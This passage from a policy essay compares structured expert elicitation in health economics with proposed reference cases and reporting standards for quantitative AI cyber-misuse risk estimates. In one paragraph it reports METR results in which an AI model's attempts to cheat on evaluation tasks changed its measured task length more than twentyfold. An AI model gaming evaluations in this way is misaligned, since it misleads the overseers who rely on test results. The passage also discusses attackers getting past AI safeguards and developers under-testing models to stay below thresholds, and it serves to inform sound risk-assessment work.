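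The analyst then averages the experts' distributions with equal weights. Any adjustments should be made to make the answers more coherent, for example so that the probabilities of all the outcomes add up to one, and not to reduce disagreement. The company records each expert's reasons and tries to find out why the answers differ, since two cardiologists may be thinking of different kinds of patients. It documents and justifies all its choices of method, and experts from outside the panel review the result.

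### Which steps have experimental support

Elicitation methods are difficult to test because nobody can see what an expert really believes. Bojke and colleagues addressed this by controlling what participants knew, showing them simulated results for an abstract medical problem before asking for their estimates. The researchers knew what the simulated data implied, so they could measure how far each estimate was off and whether the participant was overconfident or underconfident.

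The first experiment compared a method that fixes the intervals, chips and bins, with one that fixes the probabilities. Both represented participants' uncertainty about equally well, with some preference for chips and bins. In the second, participants had to apply what they had learned to a population with a different success rate, and this did not appear to make their estimates worse. In the third, participants saw a summary of the group's answers and could change their own. Those who changed their answers were no more or less accurate than those who didn't, which casts doubt on methods that depend on repeated rounds of revision.

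These results are useful but narrow. The experiments tested how well people express information they have just seen on a screen, whereas a cardiologist draws on years of memories, some more vivid than others. Most of the other choices have even less evidence to support them.

| Choice in the protocol | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Ask about simple, observable quantities | Guidelines agree on splitting up complex quantities; no experimental evidence |
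| Recruit at least five experts | Guidelines suggest five to ten |
| Train experts about bias | Weak evidence that training reduces anchoring and overconfidence |
| Use either fixed intervals or fixed probabilities | The project's own experiment |
| Question experts separately | Partly the project's experiment on revision, partly cost and the risk of bias in groups |
| Average with equal weights | Common practice and simplicity |

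*Developing a reference protocol for structured expert elicitation in health-care decision-making* (Bojke, Soares and colleagues, 2021), the project's full report, describes a lack of empirical evidence for almost all the choices about how to elicit judgements. The protocol is therefore flexible, even though the report calls it a reference case. A body that adopts it can fix more of the choices for consistency, much as NICE fixes its discount rate. One risk is that a method that made experts overconfident would do so in every submission.

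### Other ways to run a panel

ISPOR, a professional society for health economics, set up a task force to compare the Medical Research Council protocol with four others. The table summarises the main differences between that protocol and three of the others, as found by Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024) in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*.

| Protocol | Contact between experts | How the answers become one | Main drawback |
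|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Research Council | Optional, after separate answers | Average with equal weights | Face-to-face sessions can be hard to arrange |
| Sheffield framework | Group discussion, after separate answers | The group agrees on one distribution | Discussion can introduce bias and understate uncertainty |
| Modified Delphi | Anonymous summaries between rounds | Average after a fixed number of rounds | Slow, and less suitable for complex questions |
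| Cooke's method | None required | Average weighted by test scores | Good test questions are hard to find |

In the Sheffield framework, after the experts have argued, the facilitator asks them what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing the discussion. The experts don't have to change their own minds. If they remain divided, the observer should be less certain. This takes a skilled facilitator, and a senior professor may still dominate the discussion.

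Delphi prevents this by keeping the experts apart. Each expert sees an anonymous summary of the group's answers, often with reasons, and may revise their own answers before the next round. In older versions the rounds continued until the experts agreed, but researchers have no settled definition of agreement. For single figures, they have required anything from 51% to 80% of the panel to agree. The European Food Safety Authority's version, which the task force examined, has a fixed number of rounds.

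Cooke's method is the only one of the four that always tests the experts. They answer questions whose answers the organisers know, and their judgements get more weight if their ranges contain the truth about as often as they should and are narrow enough to be informative. Colson and colleagues, whom the task force cites, used it to forecast antibiotic resistance, with ten test questions about resistance rates in past years. The task force points out that someone can be well informed and still biased. A specialist with a stake in the drug being assessed might do very well on the test and so get more weight on the question where that stake could bias their answer.

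Soares and colleagues found little to no empirical evidence for choosing between these approaches, so their advice is mostly about practical fit. For a new technology with little evidence, they suggest group discussion, because the experts can learn from one another. If the decision-maker mainly wants to know how uncertain the experts are, they advise against methods that aim for consensus. Both situations apply to AI risk. To follow both pieces of advice, a regulator could collect separate answers first, then hold the discussion, and publish the results of both stages. The task force also warns that elicitation may not be worth doing if experts know too little to narrow the range.

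### How the combining rule changes the answer

Suppose three security experts put the chance that attackers will shut down a power company in the coming year at 10%, 20% and 60%. The median, or middle answer, is 20%. The Medical Research Council's rule, applied to a single probability, gives the arithmetic mean, 30%.

A third rule takes the geometric mean of the odds. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so the three answers become 0.111, 0.25 and 1.5. Then:

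(0.111 × 0.25 × 1.5)^(1/3) ≈ 0.347, and 0.347 ÷ (1 + 0.347) ≈ 26%

If a shutdown would cost €100 million, expected damage is €20 million, €26 million or €30 million, depending on the rule. If the regulator's limit is €25 million, the developer passes with the median and fails with the other two, although the experts and their answers are the same.

The rules also respond differently when one expert changes her mind. Suppose the lowest answer falls from 10% to 1%.

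| Combining rule | Answers of 10%, 20%, 60% | Answers of 1%, 20%, 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 20% | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 26% | 13% |
| Arithmetic mean | 30% | 27% |

The median stays the same, the arithmetic mean changes a little, and the geometric mean falls by half. An expert who answered 0% would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the others answered. This sensitivity matters for rare events, where one expert may say one in a thousand and another one in a million.

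Another weakness of the arithmetic mean is that the result depends on whether the analyst averages the experts' answers before or after they are updated on new evidence. Suppose new evidence triples the odds of an attack. If the analyst averages the original answers and then updates the result, the average of 30% becomes 56%. If each expert updates first and the analyst then averages, the result is 50%. The geometric mean of odds gives 51% either way. Oakley and colleagues note that there is no obvious reason to prefer either order when averaging probabilities.

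Weights can matter more than any of this. If the three experts, in the order above, had weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 based on their test scores, the weighted mean would be 18%. Reversing the weights would raise it to 43%.

When experts give whole distributions, the rule for combining them also affects how uncertain the panel appears. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that the figure lies between 5% and 15%, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 45% and 55%. Averaging the ends of their ranges, as some protocols do, gives 25% to 35%, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the two distributions gives a 90% range of about 6% to 54%, if both are bell-shaped, with most of the probability near the two ends. The wider range better describes what the panel believes.

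If a company reports only that "the experts' estimate was 30%", readers can't tell whether every expert answered 30% or whether different answers were combined to give that figure. Readers need the individual answers to see how much the experts disagreed and to try another rule for combining them. They also need to know which rule the company used so that they can check its calculation. It also helps if the company names the rule before it collects the answers, because afterwards it could choose the rule that gives the result it prefers.

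### A standard for one recurring question: long-term survival

Cancer drugs often reach NICE before anyone knows how long patients will live, so the cost per QALY can depend heavily on which curve the company uses to extrapolate survival beyond the trial. Companies commonly show doctors several curves and ask which look plausible. The doctors may then anchor on the curves they were shown, and their answers don't indicate how uncertain they are.

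Technical Support Document 26 sets out a better way to estimate how many patients will be alive after a trial ends. It comes from the Decision Support Unit, a group of academics funded by NICE, and is advice rather than formal NICE policy. In it, Oakley and colleagues ask experts, at a minimum, to give a probability distribution for the share of patients alive at a single date after the trial, and to describe what they think might make the risk of death rise or fall after the trial ends, such as ageing, the progress of the disease or a drug that stops working.

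The company has to choose a date by which the curves have diverged, because otherwise an expert's answer wouldn't help it choose between them. But if the date is too late, nearly all the patients may have died by then, or the experts may be unwilling to guess. The experts receive a dossier with the trial data and death rates in the general population, but they don't see the company's projections until they have given their own figures.

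Each expert first names a lowest and a highest plausible value. She then gives a median and two quartiles, which split the range into four parts that she thinks equally likely to contain the truth. Oakley and colleagues illustrate this with three hypothetical experts:

| Share of patients alive | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest plausible value | 20% | 15% | 30% |
| Upper quartile | 12% | 12% | 20% |
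| Median | 10% | 11% | 12% |
| Lower quartile | 8% | 10% | 10% |
| Lowest plausible value | 0% | 8% | 7% |

Expert B thinks anything above 15% is implausible, while expert C sees a 25% chance that the figure is above 20%. Under the guidance, this is a significant disagreement, so the facilitator asks B to justify the 15% limit and C to respond. Reporting only the best estimates would make the panel look nearly unanimous, because the medians are so close.

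The facilitator can also check whether the numbers match what the experts said about the risk of death. In the example, if that risk stayed constant from late in the trial onward, between 6% and 21% of patients would probably be alive at the chosen date. Expert C's upper limit of 30% makes sense only if C thinks the risk might fall, and expert A's lower limit of 0% only if A thinks it might rise. Expert B's whole range lies between 6% and 21%, so this check can't show whether B's numbers match what B said.

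The company uses the results to rule out survival curves. It drops those that fit the trial data badly, then those that conflict with the experts' views on how the risk will change, and finally those whose range at the chosen date barely overlaps the experts' range. If several curves remain, it reports a cost per QALY for each.

The guidance differs from the Medical Research Council protocol in several ways. It tentatively sets a minimum of three experts instead of five, so that two can check the opinion of the first, but recommends aiming for more. It recommends quartiles over chips and bins, because an analyst who sets up the bins may suggest values to the expert and choose bins that are too wide or in the wrong place. It also advises against surveys that experts fill in alone. Both documents are careful and linked to NICE, so their differences indicate how much in this field is still convention.

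An elicitation takes a reasonable amount of time for a decision about an expensive drug. Oakley and colleagues allow about three months to recruit the panel and arrange dates, two hours for training, 15 minutes for each expert to answer each question, and an hour to discuss the first question. Much of the preparation can be reused, since many cancer appraisals face the same problem. An AI regulator could write similar guidance for a question that many risk models share, such as how many groups will attempt a certain kind of attack.

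### What a complete report contains

In 2016 Iglesias and colleagues published *Reporting Guidelines for the Use of Expert Judgement in Model-Based Economic Evaluations*, which Oakley and colleagues cite in their review of reporting practice. Their own test is whether another team could repeat the exercise in principle from the company's description. Together with the advice of Bojke and colleagues and the ISPOR task force, this suggests that a complete report should contain:

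- the exact question, including the population and date it refers to, and why existing data could not answer it;
- the experts' names, expertise and conflicts of interest, and how the company found and chose them;
- the training and evidence they received, including any of the company's own projections;
- the protocol, any departures from it, and whether the experts answered alone, in a group or both;
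- each expert's estimate and range, with reasons, and any later revisions;
- the method of fitting distributions, the combining rule, any weights, and the combined result;
- how the model uses the result, and how far the model's output moves under other reasonable choices.

Oakley and colleagues want the experts' names published but their individual answers anonymised. Readers can then judge the panel as a whole, and an expert can give an unpopular answer without having to defend it in public. In a panel of three, though, the experts' colleagues may be able to guess who gave which answer.

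The list would work for an AI risk model too. In the earlier power company example, the developer assumed that twenty criminal groups a year would attempt an attack. Suppose this figure was the mean of five experts' answers, which were 5, 8, 12, 15 and 60. The mean gives the AI system an uplift of €40 million a year over a world without AI, while the median, 12, gives €24 million. With the full list, a regulator could see that the difference comes from one expert and read that expert's reasons for expecting sixty groups.

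## The case for a mandatory reference case for AI risk estimates

If a developer published a full report on its expert panel, a regulator could find out why the developer had assumed twenty criminal groups a year. But a second developer might have asked about other kinds of attackers, left out an attack that its system makes much easier, or subtracted a different baseline. Even knowing all these choices, the regulator might be unable to tell which system was more dangerous. A reference case would make both developers run one analysis the same way and stop either from reporting only the assumptions that made its system look safest.

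### How the comparator changes the answer

In another example with invented numbers, a new AI system helps with hacking. Once it is available, attackers of a certain kind make 30 attempts a year, 8% of them succeed, and each success causes $50 million in harm. Expected harm is 30 × 0.08 × $50 million = $120 million a year. To find how much of this is due to the system, the developer has to subtract the harm that would have happened without it.

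| Comparator | Attempts a year | Share that succeed | Expected harm | Harm the new system adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A world without AI | 20 | 5% | $50 million | $70 million |
| A world with existing models | 28 | 7.5% | $105 million | $15 million |

The developer can report $70 million or $15 million without changing any assumption about its own system. If the regulator's limit were $50 million, the system would pass or fail depending only on the comparator.

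Both figures are useful. Blocking the system would prevent $15 million of harm a year if attackers carried on with existing models, so that figure matters most for a decision about one release. The $70 million also includes the $55 million that earlier models had already added. A regulator that looked only at the smaller figure, with a limit of $20 million, could approve five such releases in a row and see expected harm rise by $75 million. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that most companies' safety frameworks compare new models with existing AI. They warn that this can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal.

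The frameworks don't agree on a comparator, though. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compared the cyber thresholds of three leading companies. Google DeepMind's September 2025 threshold concerns the severe harm a model would add to a world without generative AI. OpenAI's April 2025 "High" threshold names no comparator and depends on what the model can do, such as carrying out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic, the third company, had put off setting a cyber threshold and dropped the category in February 2026.

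A few companies have put numbers in their thresholds, but the numbers measure different things. According to Jackson and colleagues, the developer Magic chose a tenfold cut in the cost of certain attacks, while Meta referred to software flaws that would take expert teams at least a month to find. OpenAI's 2023 draft used a doubling of the speed at which people carry out key hacking tasks, a threshold the company later removed. Converting one of these measures into another requires a model of how attacks lead to harm.

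Anterola and colleagues also worry that if one company adopts a weaker threshold, or one that outsiders can't check, its rivals will come under pressure to match it. A common minimum would reduce that pressure, because each company would know that its rivals had to meet it too.

### How far the supporters of standard modelling go

Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, make a detailed case for quantitative risk models in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025). They reviewed nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that national regulators often require companies in such fields to model their risks, and that international bodies often write the standards for doing so. Bank regulators, for example, describe a severe recession or market crash and make banks calculate whether they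 would survive it. Banks would probably choose milder scenarios if they set their own.

Touzet and colleagues sketch a regulatory process for AI in which regulators require developers to model their risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with preset limits before certifying an AI system for release. NICE works in a similar way. They call this process "one coherent option" and leave the choice of institutions, and of how much risk to accept, to policymakers. They want models that start from scenarios and account for the links between events, but they don't propose a fixed comparator or time horizon.

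Touzet and colleagues argue against relying on safety cases alone. A developer that writes a safety case looks for evidence that its system is safe, and it can build a convincing argument without looking for all the ways the system might cause harm. They would rather the developer map the routes to harm first and then use the result as evidence in the safety case.

Their survey also shows the limits of what a reference case could do. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which certifies submarines, does not accept probabilistic risk assessments as evidence because nobody can verify them. Nuclear regulators use probabilities, but they also require proof that a plant can withstand certain accidents, however unlikely. Touzet and colleagues want AI regulators to combine the two approaches and demand proof for harms so severe that their probability must be zero. Developers can't supply such proof for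 current systems. A regulator that adopted this view would need a reference case for its estimates and a separate rule for the worst outcomes.

Anterola and colleagues, at Brown University and the French Centre for AI Safety, come closer to a reference case by proposing a common minimum threshold and a shared way to measure whether a model has reached it. Companies could still set stricter thresholds. They think this is feasible for cyber attacks, although all their numbers are provisional. They found too little evidence to support any number for biological weapons, and used the method there only to identify what evidence was missing.

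None of these researchers discusses health technology assessment, so the case for copying it has to combine their arguments with the example of NICE, which prescribes its methods to ensure consistency. An AI regulator could start from the method in the SaferAI papers.

### From benchmark scores to expected harm

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe that method in six steps.

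The modellers begin by choosing scenarios. They sort possible attacks by attacker, victim and type of attack, which gives 560 combinations in the paper's cyber example. There are too many to model, so the modellers use past incidents and expert advice to select the ones that seem to matter most, and they also keep some that AI may newly make possible. If developers made this selection themselves, they could omit the scenario in which their system helped attackers most.

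They then divide each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. In the example above, the 30 attempts could come from ten groups that each try three times. An attempt succeeds only if the attacker completes every step. Suppose there are three steps, and an attacker who reaches each one has a 50% chance of completing the first, 40% the second and 25% the third. The attempt then succeeds 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 5% of the time, as in the world without AI. An AI system that raises only the last of these chances, from 25% to 40%, raises the probability of success to 8%. Modellers can then see which step the system makes easier, and so where better defences would help most.

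The modellers next set a baseline, the value each factor would have if attackers had no AI or got no real benefit from it. They take these values from incident reports, case studies and statistics, and ask an expert in the field to review them. Murray and colleagues tested one reviewer by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons for those three. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and the errors were deliberate.

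The modellers can't observe what an unreleased system does in the world, so they use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for AI systems, as an indicator of its abilities. They would learn more from red-team exercises and trials with human participants, but these are expensive and cover only one system at a time. A suitable benchmark must have tasks relevant to the attack, be accepted by researchers in the field, and be hard enough that the best systems still fail much of it. The modellers rank its tasks by difficulty.

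Experts then connect the benchmark to the factors. The modellers ask each expert what value a factor would take if a certain task were the hardest that the attackers' AI could reliably solve. They repeat the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, the expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts follow the IDEA protocol, a variant of Delphi, in which they answer alone, discuss their reasons as a group and then answer again. When a more capable model is released, the modellers can read off a new estimate from these answers without reconvening the panel.

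In the last step, a computer combines the answers. Suppose an expert's best guess for the damage from one attack is $40 million, and the fitted range runs from $20 million to $120 million. The method gives the best guess four times the weight of each end, so the mean is:

($20 million + 4 × $40 million + $120 million) ÷ 6 = $50 million

The mean is above the best guess because the range extends further upwards than downwards. The computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, calculates the expected harm and repeats this many times. It draws all the values from one expert at a time so that it doesn't combine one person's pessimism about the number of attackers with another's optimism about their skill. The result is a range of possible harm with a probability for each level. A developer could tell the regulator, for example, that there is a 10%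 chance that expected damage exceeds $1 billion a year.

Regulators already use limits of this kind elsewhere. The US aviation regulator, for example, requires that failures which would bring down an aircraft occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Numerical predictions can also be shown to be wrong, which Murray and colleagues count as an advantage. Almost any statistics would fit a prediction of "significant" harm, but if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and consistent yearly statistics show no change, the modellers know they must look for an error.

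The experts' ranges probably miss much of the harm from rare but enormous attacks, because they reflect uncertainty about average damage. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling these attacks separately.

### Nine cyber risk models

The SaferAI team and its partners then applied the method in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They used two benchmarks of 40 tasks each. Cybench contains problems from security competitions, and BountyBench contains real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards.

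In seven of the nine models, expected damage was higher with the AI systems of October 2025 than without AI. The largest proportional rise was in phishing by amateurs. The estimates rose further with a hypothetical system that could solve every task in both benchmarks. The cause of the increase varied by scenario. AI brought in more attackers in some and raised the success rate or the damage in others.

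The researchers divide the credit between factors by taking logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. In the invented example, AI raises expected harm from $50 million to $120 million, or 2.4 times. Attempts rise 1.5 times and the success rate 1.6 times. The share due to attempts is therefore:

ln 1.5 ÷ ln 2.4 ≈ 46%

The other 54% comes from the success rate. If all developers reported this split, a regulator could see whether two systems with the same total needed different safeguards, such as stricter limits on who gets access or better filters on what the system will do.

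In the remaining two models, which cover espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, expected damage fell when attackers used AI. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the friction of working with unreliable tools and partly to how they obtained the estimates. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part, and those nine worked on only one scenario. For the other scenarios, the researchers used an AI model to simulate five different experts. The simulated experts sometimes gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which excluded the possibility of very large damage and so lowered the mean.

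In the scenario that both human and simulated experts estimated, ransomware attacks on small companies, the human experts expected a much larger increase in risk, more than ten times larger in some comparisons. Whichever group was closer to the truth, a developer that used simulated experts could not compare its result with that of a rival that used human experts. A reference case would therefore have to specify who makes the estimates as well as how to combine them.

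All nine models assume that attackers can get past an AI system's safeguards, and they leave out new defences. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They also relied on benchmarks that are becoming outdated. They treated a score of 55% on Cybench as the state of the art, but by July 2026 Anterola and colleagues put the top score at about 93% and rejected the benchmark as too easy.

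The study still supports a reference case in one respect, because one procedure worked for nine very different attacks and gave results in the same unit. But the same team built all nine models, and the study did not test whether two teams using the method independently would reach similar figures, which a regulator would also want to know.

### Networks and bands

Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, would put more weight on the links between events. They propose Bayesian networks with variables such as the quality of AI-written phishing messages. They would start with small networks for a few important thresholds and add evidence as it came in.

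The links can change the answer considerably. Suppose an attack has two steps. Half the attackers are skilled and have a 40% chance at each step, and the other half have a 10% chance. The average chance at each step is 25%. An analyst who multiplied the averages would get 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25%. But the attackers who complete the first step are mostly the skilled ones, so the correct figure is:

0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 8.5%

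If there are 30 attempts a year and each success causes $50 million in harm, expected annual harm is about $94 million by the first calculation and $128 million by the second. A developer could get the lower figure even if its data about each step were accurate.

The SaferAI models are also Bayesian networks, though simple ones. Their experts estimate the probability of each step assuming the previous one succeeded, so an expert who understood the example would answer 34% for the second step instead of 25%. However, the models don't link the success rate to the number of attackers, even though more people would presumably try an attack if it became easier.

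Networks also give a rule for combining opinion with new data. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a number of observations, with more observations for a more confident expert. Suppose an expert's estimate of 20% counts as ten observed attacks, two of them successful. If five of the next ten real attacks succeed, the new estimate is (2 + 5) ÷ 20 = 35%. A regulator could prescribe this calculation so that developers couldn't keep a convenient old estimate after the evidence changed.

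However, Jackson and colleagues note in their later workshop paper that the calculations and the number of inputs both become hard to manage as a network grows. An event with five possible causes, each present or absent, needs up to 32 separate probabilities, and experts would have to supply most of them.

It may be unreasonable to require precise probabilities for an event that nobody has seen happen. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses broad bands instead. The developer multiplies three probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone misuses it if it does, and that harm follows if they do. If these are 50%, 10% and 2%, the result is 0.1%. The developer reports the band that contains this figure and one of six severity levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic. A table then combines the two into one of ten risk levels.

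Bands would make exact figures less contentious. If a regulator used tenfold bands for added harm, such as $10–100 million, the $70 million and $15 million in the comparator example would fall in the same band. The developer would gain nothing by choosing the comparator that gave the lower figure, but the regulator would not see the nearly fivefold difference between them. Near the edge of a band, a small change in assumptions could still move a system up or down a level. Bands would therefore still need a fixed comparator, although they might be a sensible starting point for biological risks, where there is less evidence.

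### What outsiders can learn from a common test

Standard tests already let outsiders make some comparisons that risk estimates don't. Anterola and colleagues base their proposed minimum for cyber risk on a test in which a model has to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. No model from before 2026 completed it. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, averaged 11 steps. Two models released in April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, both averaged 22 steps, but GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six.

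If the two developers had each designed their own network, a reader could not have told whether the gap between two and six came from differences between the models or between the tests. But the test measures only what a model can do in a simulation. A regulator would need a risk model to estimate expected harm from those results, and without a reference case each developer could choose its own risk model.

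Test conditions also need to be standardised. The proposal would require a developer to add safeguards once its model's completion rate was clearly above zero, so changing the conditions could determine whether the rule applied.

Performance on this test improves by up to 59% when a model's computing budget is multiplied by ten, with no sign of levelling off. A developer could therefore stay below the threshold by testing its model on a small budget. Ten attempts are also very few, so two successes are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%. Mythos Preview's six successes come from a later evaluation, and an earlier report listed three. Anterola and colleagues would fix the budget, the software around the model and the number of attempts in advance, and require developers to report the range of compatible true rates as well as the score.

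### What an AI reference case could contain

The table below, modelled on NICE's summary table, illustrates what a regulator might prescribe for misuse risks. None of the researchers cited here has proposed it.

| Element | Illustrative rule | What a developer could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator | A world without advanced AI for the main result, and a world with existing models for a second one | Report only the smaller increase |
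| Scenarios | The regulator's list for each type of risk, plus any worse scenario the developer knows of | Leave out the attack its system helps with most |
| Actors | Set types, from amateurs to states, with shared estimates of how many there are | Assume that few people will try |
| Time horizon | One year from release, and also five years for models that anyone can download | Stop counting before misuse spreads |
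| Safeguards assumed | One result with no safeguards and one with safeguards that outsiders have tested | Take it for granted that the safeguards work |
| Harm measure | Expected damage in dollars and expected deaths, kept separate, and the chance of exceeding a set level of each | Pick the measure on which its system looks best |
| Dependence between steps | Probabilities that assume the earlier steps succeeded, and explicit links for shared causes | Multiply the steps as if they had nothing to do with each other |
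| Departures | Extra analyses alongside the standard one, with reasons and the size of the effect | Replace the standard result |

Safeguards could matter as much as the comparator. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers get full access to a system's abilities, but suggest that later models could multiply the added harm by the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards. If a developer put that probability at 20%, the $70 million in the example would fall to $14 million. The developer might be right, and a rule that ignored safeguards would give it no credit for building good ones. If the developer reported results with and without safeguards, the regulator could see that $56 million of the reduction depended on the safeguards and focus on testing them.

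Anterola and colleagues treat the way a company releases a model similarly, multiplying expected harm by a factor that depends on who has access. The factor is 1 for public access through the company's own service and lower for access limited to selected customers. It may be higher for a model that anyone can download and modify. They calculate that a model with real hacking ability would have to be about 98.5% less exposed than under public access to keep expected harm below $1 billion a year. This figure depends on their provisional assumptions, and they present it as a target for auditors to check.

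It also rests on their baseline of $500 billion a year in global cybercrime damage, which has a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth as much, because victims report only some of their losses and the figure isn't meant to be global. Two developers who agreed on everything about their models could still give very different estimates of added harm if one started from $500 billion and the other from $16.6 billion. A regulator can't remove the uncertainty in the baseline, but it can set one figure and one range for everyone and revise them when better data arrive.

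The reference case also needs to specify how to measure harm, because the expected-harm models add up the harm from all attacks in a year, while California's definition covers a single incident. Requiring both the annual total and the chance of a very large single incident would cover the two kinds of danger.

A developer could still argue for its own method. In the example, it would report $70 million as the standard result and $15 million as a second result, and could explain why blocking the release would prevent only the smaller amount. It could also add a more detailed network if it thought the standard model handled dependence badly. The regulator might accept these arguments, but it could first compare the $70 million with other developers' standard results.

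Making the reference-case analysis compulsory matters because the developers with the worst figures would have the most reason to leave it out. Even American health economists, who had less at stake, often ignored their voluntary reference case. Anterola and colleagues point out that California's SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own framework but not for missing a shared minimum standard. They think outsiders could already check part of their cyber threshold with standard tests, but no existing body can force a company to let auditors examine its safeguards or penalise it if its claims don't hold up.

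## The case for reporting standards without a prescribed method

To write a reference case for AI risk, a regulator has to choose a comparator, a set of scenarios and a type of model, and experts haven't agreed on any of them. A reporting standard avoids those choices, because a developer using any method can disclose its assumptions, its evidence, which experts it used and where they disagreed. A regulator could therefore introduce a reporting standard now and prescribe methods later, if researchers find good ones. Prescribing a method too early might lead every company to make the same mistake.

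Much of the support for this position comes from the workshop that Jackson and colleagues held with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They want better quantitative models as well as disclosure, but most of their recommendations don't depend on which method turns out best.

### What the workshop supported

Risk modellers can choose between fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks and several other structures, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on which structure suits which AI risk. Most current models also treat their inputs as independent. This is rarely justified, but a model with ten inputs has 45 pairs to check for possible links. A reporting standard would at least require developers to state which links they had ignored.

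The participants came close to agreeing that the field will need several models instead of one. Suppose one model estimates an AI system's uplift at €40 million a year and another estimates it at €120 million. Identity checks on users would prevent €20 million of the harm in the first model and €50 million in the second, while a filter on the system's answers would prevent €10 million and €15 million. The second estimate of the risk is three times the first, but identity checks prevent more harm than the filter in both models. A regulator could therefore decide which safeguard to require first, even though it couldn't tell whether the system exceeds a limit of €100 million. It would also know to look for the assumption that separates the two models.

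Participants also warned that risk models cover only some of the ways AI could cause harm, so many estimates may be closer to a lower bound than to a best guess. A developer could easily state which of the two it is reporting. Participants complained that companies have no standard templates for reporting the results of tests of AI systems, and they thought better reporting standards would be a worthwhile near-term step.

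They did not agree on how often developers should update their models. Most thought developers should do so in response to new evidence, such as a more capable AI system, a new kind of attack or the failure of a central assumption. A fixed yearly review could come too late when the technology is moving fast, or waste effort when nothing has changed.

### An assumption register

To notice that an assumption has failed, somebody must have written it down. Jackson and colleagues suggest tracking the assumptions behind each input to a model, along with the evidence for them and the developer's confidence in them. This is often called an assumption register. An entry for the power company example might look like this, with invented details:

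| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Twenty criminal groups a year will attempt an attack, with or without the AI system |
| Source | Mean of five experts' answers (5, 8, 12, 15 and 60); no data on attempts that failed |
| Confidence | Low, because one expert accounts for much of the mean and none had seen evidence on whether AI attracts new groups |
| Effect on the result | Uplift is €40 million a year; each extra group that the AI attracts adds €3 million |
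| What would overturn it | Police or insurers' reports of 24 or more groups in a year, which would put uplift above the regulator's limit of €50 million |

The last two fields come from the earlier uplift calculation, with *n* groups instead of twenty once attackers have the AI system:

uplift = (*n* × 0.03 × €100 million) − (20 × 0.01 × €100 million) = €3 million × *n* − €20 million

The figure is €40 million with 20 groups, €49 million with 23 and €52 million with 24. A regulator that saw only the €40 million might think the system was comfortably under the limit. The register shows that four more groups would put it over, and that the experts' answers ranged from 5 to 60.

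A recent test result shows how much one such entry can matter. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time. According to *Five Things*, in the newsletter mattsbiodefense (2026), METR gave three figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours if it counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not regard any of them as a robust measurement. If a rule had prescribed one way of counting, METR would have reported a single figure, and readers might not have learned that the result could vary more than twentyfold.

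### CHEERS, and whether checklists work

*Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards 2022 (CHEERS 2022) statement* (Husereau, Drummond and colleagues, 2022) calls for the same kind of disclosure in health economics, with 28 items that a published economic evaluation should report. Authors must name and justify their comparators, time horizon and discount rate. They must also list every input with its range and source, describe any model in detail, and declare who funded the work. According to *reporting health economic evaluations*, an article in a medical writers' journal, the creators of the original 2013 checklist wanted analysts to keep their "freedom to innovate".

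For the £400,000 treatment in the earlier example, a company following CHEERS could discount at 1.5% and report £26,700 per QALY instead of NICE's £37,500, as long as it explained why. But the company should also report how the choice of discount rate affects the findings, so a complete CHEERS report would contain something close to both figures.

In *Transparency, openness, and reproducible research practices are frequently underused*, Catalá-López, Ridao and colleagues (2023) examined 200 economic evaluations from 2019. Of the studies that cited a guideline, 66% gave the data a reader would need to recreate the main result, compared with 44% of the others. Guidelines don't necessarily explain the difference, since careful researchers may be more likely both to cite them and to report well. Only 5% of all the studies mentioned access to the raw data and the code.

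The items that matter most for AI risk may also be the hardest to get. *Methodological drivers, reporting completeness, and transferability in HPV vaccination economic evaluations* compared 33 studies with the CHEERS checklist and found that most reported their comparators and discount rates well, but that reporting was patchier on uncertainty and the justification of assumptions. Industry-funded studies averaged 73% completeness and the others 81%. Husereau and colleagues strongly discourage such scores because nobody has validated the checklist for scoring, so the gap is only suggestive.

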